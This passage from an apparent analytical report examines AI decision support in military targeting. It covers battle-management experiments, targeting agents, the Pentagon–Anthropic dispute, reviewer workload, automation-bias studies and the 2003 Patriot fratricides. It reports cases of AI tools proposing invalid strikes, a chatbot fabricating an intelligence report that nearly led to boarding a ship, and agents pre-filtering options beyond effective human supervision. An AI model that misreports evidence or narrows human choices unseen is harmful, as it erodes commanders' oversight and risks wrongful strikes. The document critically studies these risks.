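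The tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the crews working alone, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds reviewing each solution would need 50 minutes for one problem.

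The department describes the tools' accuracy as "on par with human performance" but gives no figure for human accuracy. It says one tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, which means a list of ten options would contain three bad ones on average. It also says a single adjustment would have raised the rate to more than 90 percent.

Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiment, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds and the operators produced three in 16 minutes. That is about three times as many options, not 30 times as many, and neither account explains the difference. He also said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, a tool might recommend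 an infrared-guided weapon even though clouds would block its view.

In the worked case, this would mean that the aircraft's 70 percent chance should have been close to zero, even though the software would have done the arithmetic correctly. General Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to take such factors into account, which seems plausible for weather. Software that is as accurate as a human crew can still make different mistakes. A crew used to infrared weapons would probably remember the clouds, so whoever checks the software's plans has to look for errors that a colleague would rarely make.

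### The DASH 3 experiment

In September 2025, DASH 3 gave operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom the broader task of producing whole courses of action, including routes, timing, fuel and supporting forces. They had to plan an airstrike, find new bases for aircraft and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". The humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the standard.

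The comparison is between the best of several tools, at 97 percent, and the humans as a group, at 48 percent, so some of the best tool's lead could be luck. If six tools each had a true validity of 90 percent and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 96 percent. Picking the top scorer can therefore explain a few points, but not a 49-point gap.

The test conditions probably explain more. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*) that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data and had to absorb about 20 pages of new material. Many forgot or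 misremembered parts of it.

The tools received the same material, but Ohlund said the company behind the winning tool "had normalized all the data" and "had translated all the narratives". The narratives included the commander's intent, so the company's staff appear to have helped turn that intent into something a program could use. In the field, someone would have to repeat this work whenever the orders changed. The 19 minutes and the one minute may also not be comparable if only the humans' reading and planning were timed.

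The Air Force judged the plans itself. The published accounts leave out how many plans it scored, whether the judges knew which came from machines, and how the other tools performed. DASH 3 also did little to test the weakness that General Claude had described, because the simulation could not fully include weather. People added weather by hand as events such as a closed airfield, which is different from a cloud between a missile and its target.

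DASH 3 is good evidence that software can quickly draft workable plans from well-prepared data in a situation that overwhelms people, but weak evidence that it plans better than an experienced crew doing its usual job. The most useful comparison would be between crews with and without a tool. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said some of the machine's plans were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point, which suggests a good use for the tools. But her trust in them also grew during the experiment, and growing trust can turn into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

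### Language models and agents

A program that solves the assignment problem needs numbers, but much of what a staff knows is in reports, orders and messages. A language model can answer questions about this text, summarise all the reports on one launcher, or draft a plan for people to correct. Defence officials told Terrill that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that much at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days.

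A language model can also hallucinate, for example by inventing an aircraft that the force doesn't have. A solver doesn't make that kind of mistake, though it gives a wrong answer if its hit probability is wrong. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, where the tools worked from a fixed set of documents that people had checked. A live headquarters receives reports that are late, contradictory or false, so the DASH result may not carry over. Ohlund also warned that models may not know military jargon and acronyms.

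Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that staff had deployed more than 60,000 of them on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. Most appear to have nothing to do with targeting, but some give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Stanley presents these as a replacement for static manuals. A legal adviser still has to check each strike proposal.

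On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting, MeriTalk reported. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology. The agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Unlike a chatbot, which needs an officer to ask a question first, Agent Network would present options unprompted. This could alert the staff to a launcher they had overlooked, but it could also fill the commander's day with options the software has prioritized.

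The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which is true in the sense that a person approves each target. But if the agents find 40 possible targets and present five, they have filtered out the other 35 before the commander chooses.

Agents may be unreliable and hard to supervise. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it can't be reliable on tasks that need more. Matching weapons to targets is such a task. An agent could get around this limit by passing the matching to an ordinary solver, but it would still have to give the solver the right targets, weapons and constraints.

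Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, told Defense One that he had seen agents finish weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also worried about confident agents running without records or a person responsible for them. An intelligence security official at the Pentagon, who does not work on Agent Network, expected it to be nearly impossible to govern all the department's agents. Some companies are trying to make agents' work easier to check. Danti, an American firm, says its agents compare sources and mark uncertainty, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* (2026). If the company's description of its own product is accurate, this could preserve information that a simple map symbol hides.

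### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree over who may limit the use of a model once the military has bought it. Anthropic defended its limits on two uses, arguing that mass domestic surveillance would violate people's rights and that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and objected to a private company restricting military operations. When contract talks failed, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

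Courts have so far ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck one down as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The California case depended on a law about risk from an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear restrictions built into the model, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

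Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts. A government lawyer had said the Pentagon would finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*).

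Neither of Anthropic's restrictions, as worded, covers software that proposes targets for a person to approve. The dispute still affects this software because replacing its model can change what the commander sees. In the Vals AI test, models from different companies produced very different answers about the same satellite images.

### Choosing from a list

A commander who uses these tools spends less time shaping a plan with the staff and more time choosing between finished ones. A long list of options can still lack the right one. For example, a list of three hundred ways to hit a launcher leaves out following it to its depot, jamming its communications or leaving it alone. If the right option is missing in one case out of ten, even a commander who always picks the best option listed will get that case wrong.

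The software can leave out an option for reasons the screen doesn't show. Perhaps nobody gave it a value for waiting, or an old position report showed a ship out of range when it was close enough to fire. A staff officer can make the same mistakes, but the commander can ask the officer which other options they considered and why they dropped them.

Designers could make "wait" and "do not strike" permanent options, each with an estimate of its likely consequences. They could also list the rejected options with the reason for each. In the worked case, the commander would then see that the civilian-harm limit had ruled out the missile strike on the headquarters, and that the software had assigned the aircraft to the headquarters instead of the launcher because of one extra point for the headquarters.

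## What a human can check before approving a strike

Suppose the commander has picked an option from the list: one aircraft, one bomb, against the launcher. Approving it takes a click. Checking it means finding out whether the object really is a launcher, whether it is still there and who is nearby. For that an officer needs:

- Time. Opening the record behind a symbol takes a minute or two, and getting a fresh image may take much longer.
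- Access to the evidence. A summary isn't enough. The officer must be able to see the images and reports themselves, with their dates.
- An independent source. Looking again at the same photograph won't reveal that the building has changed since.
- Competence. The officer should know what a launcher looks like from above, and which mistakes this software tends to make.
- Freedom to refuse. "No" and "not yet" have to be normal answers that don't cost an officer a good performance report.

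According to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that spring that "humans make decisions", which would be true even if an officer clicked "approve" without the time or evidence to check the strike.

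During the Iran war, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because people reading an intelligence report could not see the evidence behind it. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report and sent it on. Readers could not tell that the conclusion came from a chatbot, which would have made them wary. Aircraft were already in the air when someone examined the material more closely, according to Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026). One source told *CNN*, which broke the story, that the report was completely false. People handled every stage, but someone stopped the operation only after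 checking the material behind the report.

### How much time there is

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hope firing units using Maven will make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour. A decision can mean choosing a target or dismissing one. Probasco also reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. She doesn't combine these figures, but if a cell of 20 had to meet the hourly goal, it would have an average of 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision (20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000).

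In practice, each decision would get less time, because some of the 20 people would be steering sensors or talking to firing units. If only five of them reviewed targets, each decision would get 18 seconds.

The staff don't have to divide the time equally, though. If they could dismiss 900 obvious mistakes in 20 seconds each, the full cell would have nine minutes for each of the other 100. Nine minutes could be enough for a decent check, provided none of the 900 is a real target, such as a launcher hidden under a tarpaulin.

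Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple rule for how many reviewers a headquarters needs:

arrivals per hour × hours per check ÷ number of reviewers < 1

The left side is the share of time the reviewers are busy. Forty recommendations an hour at ten minutes each create 40 × 1/6 = 6.7 hours of work every hour, so the headquarters needs at least seven reviewers. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, it would need 167. With six reviewers and 40 recommendations an hour, the backlog grows by four targets an hour unless the reviewers cut each check to nine minutes. They probably will, because nobody can see a shortened check the way everyone can see a growing queue.

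Seven is only the minimum. Recommendations come in bursts, and some checks take far longer than others. The standard model assumes that targets arrive at random and that check times vary widely around the ten-minute average (an exponential distribution). It gives these waits before a check even starts:

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | more than there is | keeps growing |
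| 7 | 95% | 26 minutes |
| 8 | 83% | 4 minutes |
| 9 | 74% | just over 1 minute |

With seven reviewers, a target would spend an average of 26 minutes in the queue and ten under review. If the target is a launcher that stays put for 40 minutes, that leaves four minutes for the strike. An eighth reviewer would give the commander another 22 minutes. A headquarters where everyone is always busy looks efficient on paper but is the most likely to rush.

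### Rushed checks and wrong approvals

Reviewers who rush can approve more wrong strikes. Suppose the software nominates 100 targets, 5 percent of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors. They stop four wrong strikes and approve one. If the software instead nominates 1,000 targets with the same error rate, and hurried reviewers catch only half the errors, they stop 25 wrong strikes and approve 25.

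Ten times as many targets have led to 25 times as many wrong approvals. The larger number of targets accounts for a factor of 10, and weaker checking accounts for a further factor of 2.5. The software's error rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.2 percent to get back to one wrong approval with the hurried reviewers.

A headquarters can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the nominations in an exercise. It needs to plant a fair number, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If reviewers caught 40 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 percent.

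### Targets that analysts vetted in advance

The targets discussed so far have all been new, but in a real campaign many are not. Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. That averages one every 86 seconds, but the rate does not measure how long people spent reviewing each target. The United States has compiled target lists over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise them, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when they mainly need to find out what has changed.

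Drawing targets from an existing list can save a great deal of work. Suppose 800 of 1,000 targets come from a list and need a five-minute recheck each, while the other 200 are new and need half an hour each. Checking them all would take about 167 person-hours, compared with 500 if all 1,000 were new.

Checks become outdated as sites change use. If one site in a hundred changed to civilian use each year, nearly 10 percent of a list would be wrong after a decade without updates. A reviewer who only rereads the file won't see the error, because the file was correct when someone wrote it. In Albergotti's account of the Minab school, reviewers who had not compared new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the target. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) cites officials who also blame overreliance on software. A recheck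 of a building therefore has to start with a recent image, and the five minutes in the example are realistic only if someone has already obtained one.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even reviewers with enough time may accept a wrong recommendation. The usual baseline for how often this happens is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. The experimenters then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, said it came from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer.

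People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, following the advice too readily, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short introductory course could therefore make some reviewers more trusting before it makes them more careful.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

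| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of trials) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice (share of trials) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The bottom row is the most useful for a headquarters. Its estimates cover only trials in which the AI's advice was wrong, and they adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are lower, apparently because they also include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error.

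The 44 percent probably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Only about half the advice was correct, so if the figure counted only cases where cadets ignored good advice, they would have turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

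People can trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, whose crew acted against the ship's own correct data.

The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but military training may not be the cause, because the cadets also knew more about AI and the two surveys were three years apart. The public's practice score was 52 percent, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

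The design may also overstate how well both groups would do in practice, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer using Maven sees the software's box around a vehicle from the start and may never form a separate opinion. And the experiment tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they overlooked an object the software had failed to flag.

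### Confidence labels, explanations and second reviewers

The experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested in half the trials with advice and as still in testing in the other half. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of trials with the tested adviser and 4.6 percent with the one still in testing. For a comparable sample of the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to a label that had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that their trust is well calibrated, and outside the laboratory a tested system does deserve more trust. But cadets might respond the same way to a confidence score of 90 percent from a program that is right a quarter of the time.

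We can learn less from the results about time pressure, because the paper doesn't report separate error rates for the seven-second and ten-second limits, and the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. There is also no settled figure for the length of wartime reviews to compare with these limits. Kahn and colleagues think it likely that early reports were incorrect in saying Israeli reviewers in Gaza had only seconds per target.

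Adding an explanation to each recommendation can backfire. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "long vehicle, military area" sounds reasonable but would fit the fuel tanker equally well. A button that opens the original image lets the officer check the recommendation against it.

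Reviewers can also become worse at catching the software's errors as the software improves. An older review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade cuts the software's error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the reviewers relax and catch half of the errors instead of 80 percent. Out of 1,000 nominations, wrong approvals fall from ten to five. The upgrade is still worthwhile, but it only halves wrong approvals even though the software makes one-fifth as many errors.

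A second reviewer could catch some of what the first one misses. In the rushed example, a second person who worked independently and also caught half of the errors would reduce the 25 wrong approvals to 12 or 13. If that person saw the first approval and went along with it half the time without checking, about 19 would remain. A colleague's verdict can sway a reviewer, since the cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 percent) as for an AI (6.5 percent). The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the first one's decision. Adding a reviewer also divides the available time, so two people sharing 72 person-seconds get 36 seconds each.

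Public evidence from real targeting staff is scarce and mostly anecdotal. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Katrina Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each object. The account is worrying, but it doesn't include the number of wrong targets, and a targeter using a very accurate system would also accept many targets in a row.

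Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Democracy Now! that if people rubber-stamp recommendations, the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice. She is right about rubber-stamping, but the cadets followed wrong advice in about one case in twelve, so it isn't inevitable when people can see the evidence and have already formed a view.

### Searching for support

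Automation bias starts with the software's answer, but a person can also start with a wrong idea of their own and use software to support it. This is confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what fits a belief and discounting what doesn't, and a fast search engine gives the person far more material to select from.

Andrew Moore, a computer scientist who once ran Google's cloud AI business, became US Central Command's first adviser on AI in April 2023 (CENTCOM, *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore*, 2023). In an interview published on the night of the 2026 midterm elections, he described a soldier who suspects a house and thinks a black pickup parked nearby is connected with military activity. The soldier asks the AI for evidence of the connection. Within seconds it returns 15,000 supporting items, and the house may still be the wrong one. This version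 of the interview comes from Young Journalists Club, an Iranian outlet with an obvious interest in the subject (*هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی برای فرضیات*), but the reasoning doesn't depend on who reports it.

The soldier in the example asked for items that fit, and a database with years of drone video and intercepted calls will contain some that fit almost any house, so the AI would not have to invent anything. Many of the 15,000 items may also come from the same few sources, as with the duplicate reports of the launcher.

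Such a search proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one suspected house in ten is a military site, and a search for supporting evidence turns up thousands of items for 98 percent of the military sites and 90 percent of the ordinary homes. When the items appear, the probability that the house is military rises from 10 percent to just under 11. The soldier, looking at 15,000 items, will probably feel much more certain than that.

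It is more useful to ask what the staff would expect to see if the suspicion were wrong. If the house is an ordinary home, a drone that watches for a day would probably see children leave in the morning and the pickup come back with shopping. Suppose the drone sees this kind of family routine at 80 percent of ordinary homes and 10 percent of military sites. If the routine appears, the probability that the house is a military site drops from 10 percent to about 1.4 percent. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 33 percent. The staff learns far more from one day of watching for something that could prove the soldier wrong than from the 15,000 items, though even 33 percent is far too low to justify a strike.

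Designers could make the software run the opposite search every time and show both results side by side. They could also attach the original question to the file. An officer who reads "find evidence that this house is military" at the top will treat the 15,000 items differently from one who receives only the items.

### When faster software leaves time for judgement

Software can still help reviewers by saving them time. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's technology chief, said image recognition could cut an analyst's video review from many hours to 45 minutes, according to Fox News. The analyst keeps that time only if headquarters doesn't fill it with more video.

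*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a post in which Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI can turn processes of hours or even days into seconds while humans still make the final decisions. Both can be true as long as the seconds apply to gathering the data. Andrew Moore similarly told Federal News Network in October 2026 that speed should create more room for human judgement, according to the Young Journalists Club.

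Someone has to limit the queue so that reviewers have time to check each recommendation. Seven reviewers who spend ten minutes on each can handle at most 42 an hour. If the software produces 60 an hour, the commander can add at least three reviewers or leave the least urgent targets for later. If nobody makes that choice, the checks get shorter.

The commander also needs to control the deadline, which isn't always possible. Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency says that autonomous systems are shrinking the time to process intelligence before someone has to act on it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*. A launcher's crew decides when to drive off, but a permanent headquarters will usually be there tomorrow, so any rush to strike it comes from the attacker's own schedule.

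The staff need a way to use the extra time. Ten extra minutes help little if no drone can take another look or if the reviewer is not cleared to read the original intercept. The staff also need training. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, expects engineers to eliminate hallucinations eventually but thinks bad data will always be a problem. In MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), he says the best way to detect it is to have trained people question the output.

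### The congressional hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, considered whether approval amounts to control. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was a Defense Department official, so nobody on the panel could speak for the department about how long its reviews take.

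Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does not prove that a human has effective control. The Young Journalists Club reported the concern that approval becomes a formality when systems produce results faster than the operator can assess them, especially if one person works with several systems at once. For example, an operator who supervises three systems, each producing ten recommendations an hour, has two minutes to assess each one.

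A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials, worried that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this could lead to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). The department seems short of people to govern AI. By February it had filled only three of ten authorised posts for responsible AI in its central AI office, according to a Government Accountability Office report of 14 October cited by the Young Journalists Club. Those vacancies don't show that any particular strike went unchecked.

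In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for legislators to ask the department about AI targeting and civilian protection. Legislators could ask how often reviewers refuse a recommendation, but a refusal rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped checking. To tell which, legislators would also need to know how many planted errors the reviewers caught and how many recommendations each reviewer was handling per hour at the time.

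## How decision authority moves between headquarters, units and machines

Under mission command, a superior states the purpose of an operation and subordinates decide how to achieve it. A general might order a brigade to stop missile attacks on a port, and the brigade commander would decide whether to bomb the launchers, block their roads or jam their radios. The idea goes back to the Prussian army of the nineteenth century, when a message could take hours to reach headquarters and the officer on the spot usually knew more than the general.

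With a shared digital picture, a general a thousand kilometres away can now watch live video of a single truck, and may want to decide what happens to it. A junior unit can see satellite images and intercepts that once reached only senior commanders, so it could strike without asking permission.

### The cases for centralising and for letting go

The best argument for having a higher headquarters decide is that aircraft are scarce and strikes depend on each other. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that a joint air headquarters routinely handles hundreds of targets per planning cycle, and each one needs aircraft, weapons, a crew, radio frequencies and often a tanker. A brigade that calls for an aircraft can't see which other mission will lose its tanker. A mistake can also do damage far outside the brigade's area, as NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did in 1999.

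P. W. Singer's article *Tactical Generals* (2009) describes a four-star general who said he had spent two hours watching drone footage of a compound before ordering a strike, and had even picked the size of the bomb. Singer meant this as a warning, since a general who does a captain's job has less time for his own. But the general would have had to answer for any civilian deaths, and he watched the compound for far longer than a reviewer in a busy targeting cell could.

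Stanley McChrystal, who led US special operations forces in Iraq, argues instead for delegating decisions in *Team of Teams* (2015). His officers used to wake him to approve strikes, and he found that he rarely knew anything they didn't. He gave the whole force access to the same information and let lower levels decide. His task force went from 18 raids in August 2004 to about 300 a month two years later. These figures measure speed and give little indication of how many raids hit the right house, but it is hard to see how one man could have approved 300 a month carefully.

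Whether headquarters can delegate a decision depends largely on whether it can share what it knows. For example, if it learns that a peace delegation is staying in a town, it can tell the brigade and let the brigade decide. If the source is too secret to share, headquarters has to make the decision itself.

### Delegation as written conditions

A commander who wants to delegate strikes, but only some strikes, can write down the conditions. This invented table covers one night of the hunt for missile launchers:

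| Target | Area | Civilian-risk ceiling | Time window | Who may order the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher seen by two independent sensors in the past five minutes | Open desert | 0.1 expected deaths | Until 06:00 | Brigade commander |
| Same | Within 1 km of a village | 1 expected death | Until 06:00 | Division commander |
| Missile heading for the port | Within 30 km of the port | None set | During a missile alert | Air-defence system, unless its crew stops it |
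| Anything else | Anywhere | Any | Any | Joint force commander |

At 02:10 a drone and a radar both detect a launcher in the desert. The estimate of expected civilian deaths from a strike is 0.02, so the brigade commander may order one. By 02:20 the launcher has driven to within 400 metres of a village and the estimate is 0.6, which moves the decision to the division commander. If the launcher then parks beside a clinic and the estimate rises to 4, only the joint force commander can approve the strike.

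Software can check these conditions in a second and block an approval from the wrong officer, but it needs good data to do so. If the launcher appears to be 1,050 metres from the village and the position has a typical error of 100 metres, there is about a 31 percent chance that the launcher is inside the one-kilometre line, where the brigade commander has no authority over it. A cautious rule would be to apply the stricter row of the table whenever the area of error touches the line.

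The ceilings also apply to each strike separately. Forty strikes with 0.9 expected deaths each would all satisfy the second row, and together they would kill 36 people on average. A commander who approved each strike personally would probably notice the total growing. If the commander delegates approval, someone has to add a limit on the total.

The commander's work therefore shifts from approving strikes to setting the conditions for them, watching how units use those conditions and withdrawing them when they no longer fit. Watching could mean reviewing a sample of strikes each day and counting how many came close to a ceiling. Withdrawing conditions is harder because the cancellation has to reach every unit and machine that relies on them. If refugees start crossing the desert at 03:00, the first row of the table becomes dangerous at once, but a unit that has lost contact will keep using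 it. An expiry time is a useful safeguard because the permission then lapses at a set time, such as 06:00, unless someone renews it.

### Patriot and the two aircraft of 2003

Militaries have delegated the decision to fire to machines for longest in air defence. An incoming missile leaves little time to decide, so in the 1980s the United States fielded the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which can fire without a human command. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy brief, describes such weapons as selecting and engaging targets "under defined conditions", which is close to the third row of the table.

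Patriot crews can choose how much to delegate to the system, as CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* explains. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the system identifies and ranks threats and the crew fires. In automatic engagement mode, the system fires at anything that meets the set parameters unless the crew stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

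The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq had. If the Patriot crew had waited before firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

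The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew couldn't see the wider air picture and had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew killed two allies while acting within their delegated authority. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

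On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Army had already introduced safety measures to put people firmly in control, Breaking Defense reports, so those measures weren't enough.

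### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and destroyed at least eight. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two friendly aircraft lost to Patriot amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they account for two of the 11 engagements that US Patriot units made, or 18 percent.

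The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic". This would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The transponder system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, as it had in many prewar exercises. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

Automatic firing was only part of the problem, though, because people also approved firing at the wrong targets. The British inquiry states that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, and CSET reports that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode.

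Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, looked for their earlier causes. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but this was never included in operator training or procedures. Crews practised rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had atrophied. Hawley concluded in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

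Others put more weight on how the military buys and designs software. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames an earlier Patriot malfunction on a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. Engineers had a fix ready but didn't prioritize it because they doubted anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. ARI wants certification before the government awards a contract, because it thinks the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss, though other safeguards might have prevented it.

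The British findings support both explanations. The broad criteria were a design choice, and the habit of firing early came from training. Tighter criteria would probably have protected the Tornado better than reminding the firing crew to be vigilant, because the crew had one minute to find the mistake and the people who set the criteria had had months.

### How the Navy organised Aegis crews

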